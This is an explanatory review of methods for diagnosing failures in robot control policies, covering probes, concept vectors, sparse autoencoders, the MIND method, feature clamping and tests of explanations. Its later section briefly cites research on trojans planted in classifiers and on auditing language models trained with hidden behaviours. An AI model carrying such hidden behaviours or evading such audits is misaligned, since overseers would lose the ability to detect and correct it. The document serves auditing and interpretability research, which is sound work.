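Suppose the delivery cart has an end-to-end policy, and a probe for the cart's sideways position is accurate in ordinary runs. If the probe gives 0.1 m in the failing run when the cart is really 1.2 m from the line, this suggests that the network misjudged the position. If the probe gives 1.2 m and the policy still steers the wrong way, the fault is more likely in how the network turns position into steering. Neither conclusion is certain, because a probe fitted to ordinary images may be wrong on an unusual one.

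A probe also can't show that the policy uses the information. Suppose a layer of the cart's network outputs two numbers, the position $h_1$ and a number $h_2$ that is 1 when a shadow is in view. If the later layers compute the steering as $u = -0.5h_1$, a probe with $w = (0, 1)$ detects every shadow, yet shadows have no effect on the steering.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* fitted probes to $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot that puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. It measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random frame where the concept is true above a random frame where it is false. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The median AUROC was 0.998 in the part of the network that processes images and language. It was still 0.87 in an untrained copy, because an untrained network passes on some of the information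 in its input.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap between information and behaviour in five VLAs. They gave each policy several kinds of instruction, including correct, empty and negated ones. A probe identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy, yet the instruction often had little effect on behaviour. For example, $\pi_{0.5}$ did the task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to. OpenVLA-OFT also hardly needed an instruction when the scene revealed the goal, as in Fang and colleagues' tests.

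The instruction evidently gets into OpenVLA-OFT's network, but the probe result doesn't show that the network correctly represents which object the instruction names, since telling an empty instruction from a full one is easy. When OpenVLA-OFT reaches for a familiar object instead of the named one, the instruction may have too little influence on the action, or the network may misrepresent which object is named.

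### Concept activation vectors

To find out whether a concept affects the output, the engineer can combine a probe with a gradient. The direction in which the probe's score rises fastest, $v_C = w/\lVert w\rVert$, is called a concept activation vector. The sensitivity of an output $F$ to the concept is

$$S_C(h) = \nabla_h F(h)\cdot v_C ,$$

the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in that direction. For the cart whose steering is $-0.5h_1$, the sensitivity to shadows is 0. If the steering were $-0.5h_1 + 0.3h_2$, it would be 0.3, so a shadow would push the cart 0.3 m to the right.

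For an image classifier, researchers usually report the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. They repeat the calculation with vectors fitted to random sets of images, to check that a meaningless concept doesn't score as well. Like a gradient saliency map, the sensitivity is zero wherever the output has levelled off. The vector may also represent something that merely accompanies the concept, such as orange light rather than shadows.

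A more direct test is to change the activation and let the policy run. Häon, Stocking and colleagues did this with neurons in OpenVLA in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, and the researchers checked which words in the model's vocabulary that vector matched most closely. They then grouped neurons that matched words such as "fast" or "slow" and held each group at a fixed strength while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. The arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones.

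This method needs no labelled robot data, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues instead look for linear directions, which can combine many neurons. Grant and colleagues report that small corrections along such directions changed how $\pi_{0.5}$ grasped and which object it chose.

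### Policies that must act through named concepts

An engineer can also build the concepts into the policy. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the policy turns the image into a list of named values, and a second part sees only that list:

$$c_t = g(I_t), \qquad u_t = q(c_t).$$

This restores the substitution test, since the engineer can replace any value in $c_t$ with the true one.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built policies of this kind for Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). The policies extract the objects in a frame, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and apply human-readable rules to those values to choose an action. In Pong, the rules turned out to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle. The game moves that paddle up and down with the ball, so its position is a good substitute for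 the ball's height.

Ordinary deep policies had learned the same shortcut. With the opponent hidden, they played badly even though the ball was in full view. A saliency map that highlighted the ball and both paddles would have looked sensible. The bottleneck made it possible to remove the opponent from the list of concepts and train a policy that followed the ball.

The case is a clear diagnosis of reliance on the wrong cue, but Pong has only three objects that matter. A kitchen has far more, and a bottleneck policy can't use anything its designers left out. The bottleneck also has to be there from the start, because if a policy without one fails, a new policy trained with one may have a different fault.

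### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in an existing network without listing them in advance. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to represent each activation with a few active features out of many. It is needed because a layer usually represents more properties than it has numbers, so each number mixes several of them, which is called superposition.

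For example, suppose a layer of the cart's network has two numbers and represents three things, each as a direction:

- a shadow as $(1, 0)$
- the painted line as $(-0.5, 0.87)$
- a bicycle as $(-0.5, -0.87)$

A first number of −0.5 could mean the line or the bicycle. A frame with a shadow and the line gives the sum of their directions, $(0.5, 0.87)$, and neither number corresponds to a single object. The autoencoder should recover all three directions and detect the shadow and the line in this frame.

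It has an encoder, which computes a strength $\alpha_i$ for each feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the strengths and a direction $u_i$ for each feature:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\alpha &= \text{ReLU}(W h + b) \\
\hat h &= b' + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i
\end{aligned}
$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

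$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Without the second term, the cart's frame would have more than one solution. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild it exactly, but so do 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The totals are 2 and 3.5, so the second term favours the first solution, in which the bicycle is absent. Many researchers drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

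The features come without names. Someone still has to work out what each one responds to and whether the policy uses it.

### MIND, from features to a diagnosis

MIND, the method that *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes, has six steps:

1. **Fit.** Record activations while the policy runs, and fit a sparse autoencoder to them. The method treats each token separately, where a token is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action.
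2. **Name.** Compare each feature with a fixed list of concepts. Some concepts describe the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe decisions, such as "gripper closes next".
3. **Test the names.** Check on held-out runs that each name still fits.
4. **Clamp.** For features that represent decisions, hold one at a high value while the policy runs, and see whether the arm does what the name predicts.
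5. **Raise an alarm.** Monitor the named features during a run and compute a score for how much their activity resembles that of failing runs.
6. **Split the score.** Calculate how much each concept contributed to the alarm.

In the naming step, a feature's precision for a concept is the share of its firings at which the concept is true, and its recall is the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires. A concept qualifies as the feature's name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several qualify, the one with the highest recall is used. Suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper is about to close at 186 of those firings and at 1,500 moments overall. Its precision is 0.93 and its recall 0.12, so "gripper about to close" qualifies.

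For OpenVLA, the researchers fitted 16,384 features to a layer with 4,096 numbers, using nine tasks from each LIBERO suite. They tested the features' names on new starting positions and on a tenth task they hadn't used. Some names for states and some for decisions held up. When they applied the same rule to single neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of the policy, no names held up.

The alarm keeps five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on now, how often it was on over three recent periods of different lengths, and how often it switched on or off. If $z$ is the list of all these numbers, the score is $s = w\cdot z + w_0$. With $\bar z$ and $\bar s$ as the averages over successful runs, the score splits exactly into

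$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar z_j).$$

A concept's contribution is the sum of the terms for all features with that name. In one OpenVLA run, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% and a forward movement contributed 13%. Another 32% came from features that are normally always on but were off.

These figures explain why the alarm went off, but not necessarily why the policy failed. A concept can contribute a lot to the alarm because it changes after things have already gone wrong. The exact split also requires a linear score, but the researchers' best-known detection result on $\pi_{0.5}$ used a model based on decision trees, which isn't linear.

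### The gripper that closes too early

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. MIND can in principle distinguish these faults by comparing two features, one for "gripper near the bowl" and one for "gripper closes next". The table extends this comparison to cases where the gripper should close but doesn't.

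| Gripper really near the bowl? | "Near" feature | "Close" feature | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | On | Decision to close too early |
| No | On | On | Misjudged position |
| Yes | Off | Off | Failure to register that the bowl is within reach |
| Yes | On | Off | Failure to act on a correct reading |

In the recorded example, the "close" feature came on while the "near" feature was off, so MIND reported an early decision. An engineer could respond by looking for demonstrations in which the gripper closed too soon, whereas a misjudged position would call for a different response.

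The diagnosis assumes that when a feature is off, the network does not represent its concept as true. MIND's naming rule requires high precision but a recall of only 0.05, so a feature can be off in most of the frames where its concept is true. Several features can share a name, which helps. Even so, an active "near" feature is good evidence that the network represents the bowl as near, but an inactive one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A separate probe for the same concept would be a useful check.

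### Do the features control the arm?

On OpenVLA, clamping one feature had the effect its name describes for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and where distance could be measured, the arm ended 5 to 22 cm from its normal path after 20 steps. Clamping other features or random directions hardly changed the share. The effect was weaker for the other two concepts, both downward movements, where the share rose from about 35% to 68% on one group of tasks and to 54% on another.

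On $\pi_{0.5}$, clamping a feature moved the arm along the axis the feature was named for, but in the opposite direction. When the researchers clamped the feature named for movement in the positive $x$ direction, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. Probes trained on labelled data also gave directions that pointed against the one that would produce the movement.

The paper concludes that the reversal comes from how $\pi_{0.5}$ represents its decisions, and that the feature's name still identifies the right quantity. That seems reasonable for someone who only wants to read the features, but it would mislead anyone who tried to correct a movement by turning its feature up. The reversal also shows that a concept activation vector can predict a decision very well and still have a negative sensitivity to it.

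The clamping tests covered arm movements, but the early-closing diagnosis also depends on a feature for a state, "near the bowl". Nobody has shown that this feature affects when the gripper closes.

### Detection succeeds more often than diagnosis

To see whether the named features lose information, the researchers compared their alarm with one that reads the whole activation. These are the AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones, and the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm.

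| Policy and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, whole activation | False alarms, named features | False alarms, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% | 2% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 7% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 | 2% | 3% |
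| $\pi_{0.5}$, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% | 6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real stove task | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13% | 13% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real cup stacking | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% | 13% |

The named features do about as well as the whole activation. The real-robot results are too uncertain to distinguish from chance. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contain little of each failure. For the pot-lifting task, the alarm received only the opening frames, and most failures happened later.

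MIND also gives the record of active concepts to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes a short explanation. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and moving agreed with the record. But the stated type of failure was right in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and in 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could score. A mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16 of the 48 and 4 of the 8.

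So the language model added nothing to the choice of category, and the record often didn't contain the answer. On the stove task, for example, features for holding the lid activated briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped the lid. The researchers expect a richer list of concepts to help, but that may not be enough for $\pi_{0.5}$, because they found that the part of the network that produces actions doesn't represent the relevant phases of the task in a form a linear method can read.

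The categories in this test describe what happened, such as the robot never grasping a lid, so the test doesn't show whether MIND can tell an early decision from a misjudged position. Showing that would require failures whose internal cause is known, such as those caused by planted faults.

### Are most features memorized?

A policy that has memorized its training runs might have features that respond to one particular scene rather than to something general, such as grasping. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most features are of this kind. They classed 97.4% of the features they found in the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$ as memorized after training on LIBERO, and 89.2% after training on DROID, a more varied set of real robot recordings. For OpenVLA the figure was 99.6%.

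They classified the features with four measurements: the share of episodes in which a feature fires ($c$), the average number of times it switches on in those episodes ($o$), its peak strength ($a$), and how long it stays on as a fraction of the episode ($\ell$). From 30 features that they had labelled by hand, they fitted a formula for the probability that a feature is general. For LIBERO it was

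$$P = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability.

This formula is seriously biased against features that fire only once per episode. One feature fires at the start of 73% of episodes, when the arm is in its home position, whatever the scene or task. Because it fires once per episode, the formula gives it a probability of about 0.27 of being general and classes it as memorized. If it fired twice, the probability would be 0.71. Even a weak feature that fired once in every episode would get less than 0.38. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount general features for this reason.

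MIND criticizes two other choices by Swann and colleagues. They averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame before fitting the autoencoder, which mixes the image, the instruction and any action tokens. They also named features by inspecting episodes, without using a fixed rule or testing the names on other episodes. MIND changed both and named 42 to 53 concepts per task in $\pi_{0.5}$, with names that held on new layouts.

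Some independent evidence suggests that averaging matters. Grant and colleagues replaced activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction while each policy ran. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 81% of runs with separate tokens and 3% with averaged ones. But SmolVLA, a smaller robot policy, did equally well either way, and X-VLA did better with averaging. The two studies also averaged different kinds of tokens. Grant and colleagues averaged action tokens, while Swann and colleagues averaged mostly image patches.

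MIND's results show that general features exist, as Swann and colleagues also found, but not that they are common. On OpenVLA, the names that held on new starting positions covered at most 59 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary, or about 0.4%. Swann and colleagues classed 0.4% of OpenVLA's active features as general. The two percentages measure different things, because MIND can only name features using concepts on its list, and the unnamed features may be general too. Still, MIND's results are consistent with the claim that most features are specific to a few scenes.

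For diagnosis, the number of general features matters less than whether they cover the concepts involved in the failure. Swann and colleagues found some general features that affect behaviour. When they strengthened a feature for lining up with an object, the arm hovered above the object without grasping it. When they strengthened one for carrying, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. If a memorized feature dominates a failing run, the policy may be replaying a training episode. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measurements but divides general features into those that describe the present and those that predict a later state or action. Diagnosing a gripper that closes too early requires this distinction.

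### Features linked to events

MIND finds only the features that match its list. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) start with the arm's movement instead. They approximate its path with as few straight segments as possible, so that the corners mark moments such as reaching or releasing an object. They group similar moments across runs into events, then rank features by how sharply their activity changes at those events.

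To test a feature, they set it to zero while the policy runs. If $\alpha'$ is the list of strengths with that feature removed, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(\alpha') - \text{Dec}(\alpha),$$

where Dec is the decoder. This preserves whatever part of the activation the autoencoder failed to capture.

On OpenVLA, removing one of the top five features lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Removing a random feature had no clear effect, and removing the features most active around the events lowered success by only 4.2 points. The timing of a feature's changes is therefore a better guide to its importance than how strongly it activates.

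Removing a single feature had very different effects in the two parts of $\pi_{0.5}$. In the vision-language part, it never lowered success by more than 2.8 points on average. In the part that produces actions, removing a highly ranked feature usually stopped the robot from completing any task, regardless of the ranking method. A drop in success also doesn't confirm what a feature means. Features chosen for their link to one task did almost as much damage on other tasks, so many of them probably support movement in general.

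A lack of effect also doesn't prove that the policy ignores a concept. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, depending on the model. They attribute this to several features carrying the same concept.

Jin and colleagues also found that the features can leave out information the policy needs. When they replaced one layer of OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, success fell from 68.0% to zero, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a set of discrete steps, so a tiny error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors build up during the run. MIND's autoencoder for OpenVLA left about 20% of the variance unexplained on one group of tasks. MIND only reads the features, so it doesn't disturb the policy, but the cause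 of a failure could lie in what the features miss.

### Goals and movements in different parts of a policy

Several newer VLAs have one part that processes images and language and another, the action expert, that generates movements. To test what each part contributes, Grant and colleagues recorded activations during one task and inserted them while the policy attempted another. In SmolVLA, inserting them into the action expert made the arm reach for the wrong place, while inserting them into the vision-language part tended to make it stall. When the instruction was missing, changing the activations at the instruction's position restored the right goal in four of the five VLAs. The vision-language part, if the policy has one, is therefore the place to start looking for a misunderstood goal.

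The researchers also conclude that the policies store movements as fixed coordinates. When they inserted recorded activations into the last two layers of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert, the policy followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of simulated cases. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and the gripper still went to the old position in all 50 trials.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the last layers of the action expert largely determine the movement. Inserting their recorded activations at every step should therefore reproduce the recorded path whether or not the policy normally relies on coordinates. Without the insertion, the same robot went to the object's new position.

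### Patterns that precede success and failure

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 OpenVLA runs, of which 51.6% succeeded, and looked for features that were strongest in failed or successful runs. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was strongest, 29 failed. Its activity rose when the gripper reached a moka pot (a stovetop coffee maker) and stayed there without moving the pot. Another feature was strongest in runs where the robot carried an object to a basket, and 28 of its top 30 runs succeeded.

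Some of these links may reflect the task more than the robot's behaviour. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of runs at putting two moka pots on a stove, so any feature that responds to that scene will appear to predict failure. The first feature spanned four tasks, which makes this explanation less likely for that feature. The activations also came from the network's first layer and were averaged over the image, so the features may simply describe what the camera sees, such as a gripper stuck beside a pot.

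Researchers had a vision-language model describe the moments when each feature's activity rose, then tested whether the descriptions could identify similar moments in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. The descriptions suggest where to look for a cause, but the researchers didn't test for one by changing any features.

They also measured whether the alarm came in time. For each failed run, they restored saved states and let the policy continue several times to estimate the point of no return, after which it almost never recovered. With a sensitive threshold, the alarm caught 88% of failures before that point but went off in 64% of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, it caught 33% of failures before that point and went off in 14% of successful runs. Features that activate before the point of no return are better candidates for a cause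 than those that activate after it.

### Suppressing features as a repair

If certain features help cause a failure, making them less active should improve the policy. Lee, Park and colleagues tried this in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) for a fault they call state hallucination, in which a robot carries on as if it had done something it hasn't. For example, the gripper closes without grasping the object, then moves to the destination and opens anyway.

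They sorted runs into clean successes, failures with hallucination and other failures. For each feature, they measured its peak activity in a region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and averaged this over each type of run. The basic score for a link to hallucination is

$$s = \bar m_{\text{hall}} - \tfrac12\big(\bar m_{\text{success}} + \bar m_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where each $\bar m$ is one of those averages. They refined this to avoid features that are also active in successful runs, and chose the top five combinations of feature and region. They then retrained part of the policy to make these less active in runs with hallucination, and to make five combinations linked to success more active in clean runs.

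| | Runs with hallucination, before | Runs with hallucination, after | Clean successes, before | Clean successes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.0% | 44.0% | 16.0% | 52.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 40.0% | 22.9% | 39.0% | 52.4% |
| Average | 55.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 52.2% |

On a real robot, clean successes rose by an average of 20 percentage points. The choice of features mattered, since hallucination fell only to 45.8% when they were chosen without regard to image region.

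But the results don't prove that the chosen features caused the hallucinations. Lee and colleagues chose them because they were associated with hallucinations, and retraining the policy to make them less active could have changed much else in it. The only rival method they tested trained the policy away from its actions in failed runs, which nearly destroyed its ability to do the tasks. Two better comparisons would be the same retraining with randomly chosen features, and ordinary training on the successful runs.

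The name "state hallucination" also implies more than the researchers observed. They counted a gripper closing on empty air as a hallucinated grasp, but the gripper does the same in MIND's example of an early decision, where the network showed no sign of representing the bowl as near. Their category may therefore combine two faults that need different repairs. Checking the "near" and "close" features in each of these runs could show whether it does.

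### What the concepts say about a fault

Concepts are best suited to finding faults between seeing and acting in an end-to-end policy: a misjudged position, a decision at the wrong time, or an instruction that enters the network but has too little influence. They can also reveal reliance on the wrong cue if the policy has to act through named concepts, as in Pong. For other policies, there is good evidence that features can be read and used to move a robot arm, but the evidence that they identify the right fault in a particular failure is still poor.

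For the cart that fails at 17:00, an engineer would record the network's features as the shadow comes into view. If a feature that normally responds to the painted line also activates on the shadow, the network is probably treating the shadow's edge as a line. The engineer could test this by rerunning the scene with that feature clamped to its usual value for the real line. If no familiar feature responds and the autoencoder reconstructs the activation unusually badly, the training data may not have included anything like the shadow. The engineer would still have to check that data, since features don't show which images were missing.

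If a steering formula caused the failure by overreacting, the network's features may all look nearly normal, and the formula has no features to inspect.

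## How can an explanation be tested before it is believed?

Suppose an engineer concludes that the delivery cart mistook the shadow's edge for its painted line. This explanation fits the failing run, but so would several others, because the engineer reached all of them by studying that run. A fair test needs evidence that the engineer didn't use to form the explanation. There are four main ways to get it.

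| Test | What the engineer does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | Puts a known defect into a system and checks whether the method finds it | The method can find faults of that kind |
| Prediction | Uses the explanation to predict which new scenes will fail, then runs them | The explanation covers more than the original failure |
| Repair | Changes only what the explanation blames | The blamed feature or component contributed to the failure |
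| Transfer | Repeats the test on the physical machine | The failure and its trigger are not products of the simulator |

A planted fault tests a method in general. The other tests apply to a particular explanation.

### Recovering a planted fault

The main comparisons of explanation methods on planted faults date from 2020 to 2023 and all use image classifiers. None involves a controller whose actions change the next image it receives.

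In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried 15 kinds of saliency map on four faults. They compared maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Planted fault | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the background | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most maps highlighted the background |
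| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | An image's map was similar whether its training label was right or wrong (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | Randomised the weights, as in the earlier sanity checks | Several methods gave almost unchanged maps |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things | Maps often looked normal, although most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

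The background result looks encouraging. The network had clearly learned the shortcut, because it could tell empty sky from empty bamboo forest 97% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal map with all its weight on the background. A more lenient comparison, against each method's own map of the background without the animal, gave scores of 0.78 to 0.98. But the method that scored 0.98 scored only 0.075 against the ideal map, so the lenient scores are not good evidence that the maps are right.

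In that experiment the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know the cue. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes made it choose the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

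On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from the faulty network scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Maps from the sound network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. In a dog-breed task, the gradient map scored higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A bright tag on the map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

Concept activation vectors gave fewer false alarms. They revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers included those cues among the concepts to test, and even then they struggled with the blur. A third method, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, also needed a test image that contained the suspected cue. So these methods could sometimes confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, but they were poor at finding cues that nobody had suspected. *Explainer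 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, each linking a trigger to a wrong label. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

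They then tested nine tools that need no image of the trigger, because the tools themselves generate or search for features that produce the wrong label. These tools are the closest of any method in the three studies to generated counterfactual images. A thousand people, in groups of 100, looked at the resulting pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single tool, people averaged no more than 50% correct. Pictures from all nine tools together worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin, and no tool worked for triggers that were visual styles. Casper and colleagues warn that planted links tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find.

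### Planted faults in robot policies and language models

Researchers have since planted faults in policies that act. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes an experiment in which each group of training tasks has its own camera viewpoint, and the test changes which viewpoint goes with which tasks. A policy that learned to rely on the viewpoint carries out a task that was paired with it in training instead of the task it was instructed to do. The experiment was designed to test a training method, but a policy like this would work equally well for testing explanations.

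*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares two diagnoses of a planted fault on a real robot. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations paired a white background with the horizontal pull. When the researchers tested the policy against that background, it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in only 44% of runs.

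The Demo-SCORE method learns to distinguish failed states from successful ones, and it appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. *CUPID* (2025) introduced a method that estimates how each training demonstration affects the policy's success. This method picked out the demonstrations with the planted fault, a horizontal pull and a white background.

Demo-SCORE's answer is partly right. A horizontal pull is correct when nothing is on top, so the stacked book helps trigger the failure. But an engineer who knew only about the book would not know what to change in the training data.

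Neither study compares saliency maps, counterfactual images, scene changes and concepts on the same faulty policy. This comparison would be especially useful for MIND, which usually named the wrong type of failure on OpenVLA.

Vision-language models can describe what influenced them, and researchers can check those descriptions by planting cues. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) reports that adding a misleading text cue can lead models both to acknowledge cues more often and to make more of the errors that the cues suggest. A model that mentions a misleading cue may still have followed it.

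How a fault gets into a system also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench* (2026), which covers 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, the difficulty of finding a behaviour varied substantially with the training method used to plant it. A method that finds a planted fault may therefore miss a similar fault that arose another way.

### Predicting which new scenes will fail

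An engineer who understands one failure should be able to predict others. To test an explanation, the engineer draws new scenes at random, writes down which ones it implies will fail, and then runs them all. The scenes shouldn't come from the falsifier, because its failures tend to cluster.

The engineer can summarise the result with precision, the share of predicted failures that happened, and recall, the share of actual failures that were predicted. Suppose the delivery cart fails in 40 of 200 new scenes, and the engineer has three explanations for its original failure at 17:00.

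| Explanation | Scenes predicted to fail | Of those, failed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow crosses the path | 50 | 15 | 30% | 37.5% |
| The sharpest edge in view is not the painted line | 45 | 36 | 80% | 90% |
| A shadow crosses the path at about 17:00, with a bicycle 3 m away | 2 | 2 | 100% | 5% |

All three explanations fit both the original failure and the cart's success once the engineer deletes the shadow. But the shadow explanation's precision is not much better than the 20% that picking scenes at random would give. It gives false alarms for soft shadows and misses the failures caused by a garden hose or a wet tyre track. The bicycle explanation does little more than describe the original scene. The engineer needs to measure recall as well as precision, because precision alone would rank the bicycle explanation first.

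If failures are rare, random scenes contain too few of them. At a failure rate of 2%, 200 scenes would include about four. The engineer can instead run equal numbers of scenes from the group predicted to fail and the group predicted to pass. Let $p$ be the share of all scenes predicted to fail, $a$ the failure rate in that group, and $b$ the failure rate in the other group. Then $a$ is the precision, and

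$$\text{recall} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

For the sharpest-edge explanation, $p$ is 0.225, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 4/155, which again gives 90%.

Predictions should also beat a simple baseline. Sobolewski and colleagues predicted failures of OpenVLA in new runs with problems such as fog and poor light. Predicting from only the average failure rate for each combination of problems gave an AUROC of 0.86. Their model used the first image of a run and reached 0.92, so it had learned something beyond those averages.

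*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the prediction test to language models. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. If the names "max" and "min" caused the error, renaming them should make it less common. When they were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

The researchers collected many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones would change a model's behaviour. They gave it the transcript, either alone or with one of three tools, such as sparse autoencoders, for reading the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions, although the same kinds of tool had clearly helped find planted behaviours in earlier studies.

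Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour leaves conspicuous traces in a network, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the input. A natural error usually depends on an ordinary feature of the input. The tools' output almost always described both that feature and the resulting behaviour, but seldom linked them. The study only allowed the tools to read the network's activity, so it doesn't show whether changing a feature and rerunning the network would have helped. The results are still a good reason not to rely on planted faults alone.

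The same test works on a model's explanation of itself. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tests such explanations by editing the visual details in an image that a model cites for its answer, then asking the question again. In 120 examples, the cited details often failed to account for the answers.

A stable explanation doesn't necessarily predict what a controller will do. Zhang and colleagues added noise to irrelevant parts of a robot's camera images and checked how much three kinds of saliency map changed. The most stable kind, based on the size of the network's internal vector for each patch, had a similarity of 0.999 before and after the noise was added. It was the worst at tracking changes in the robot's actions, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.47.

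### Why a successful repair can mislead

If the engineer blames shadows and retraining the cart on evening images stops the failures, shadows still may not have been the cause. Evening images also contain orange light, wet roads and unfamiliar edges, and any of these could have made the difference. Retraining TaxiNet left the same doubt about why it had failed.

A better experiment changes only the shadows. The engineer starts each version from the same weights, trains it for the same number of steps, and tests it on 40 scenes that the original cart failed and that none of the versions has trained on. The results might be:

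| Extra training | Scenes that still fail |
|---|---|
| More steps on the old images | 34 |
| 1,000 evening images with shadows switched off | 14 |
| The same 1,000 images with shadows on | 10 |

Training on the images with shadows eliminates 30 failures, but more training on the old images eliminates 6, and evening images without shadows eliminate another 20. At most 4 of the 30 depend on the shadows, though someone who tried only the images with shadows would credit the shadows with all of them. Even those 4 could be due to chance, because training with a different random seed produces a different network, so the engineer should repeat each version several times.

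The repair should also leave unrelated failures unchanged. If the diagnosis is that the network was never trained on shadows, training it on shadows shouldn't fix failures caused by a garden hose. If it does, the fault was probably broader than the diagnosis.

An engineer can avoid the side effects of retraining by changing one part of the existing controller, such as by clamping a single feature or replacing the steering formula. This gives stronger evidence because everything else stays the same, but it still shows only that the change was enough to prevent the failure. In the substitution tests, for example, a gentler steering formula also rescued a cart whose position estimates were wrong by a metre.

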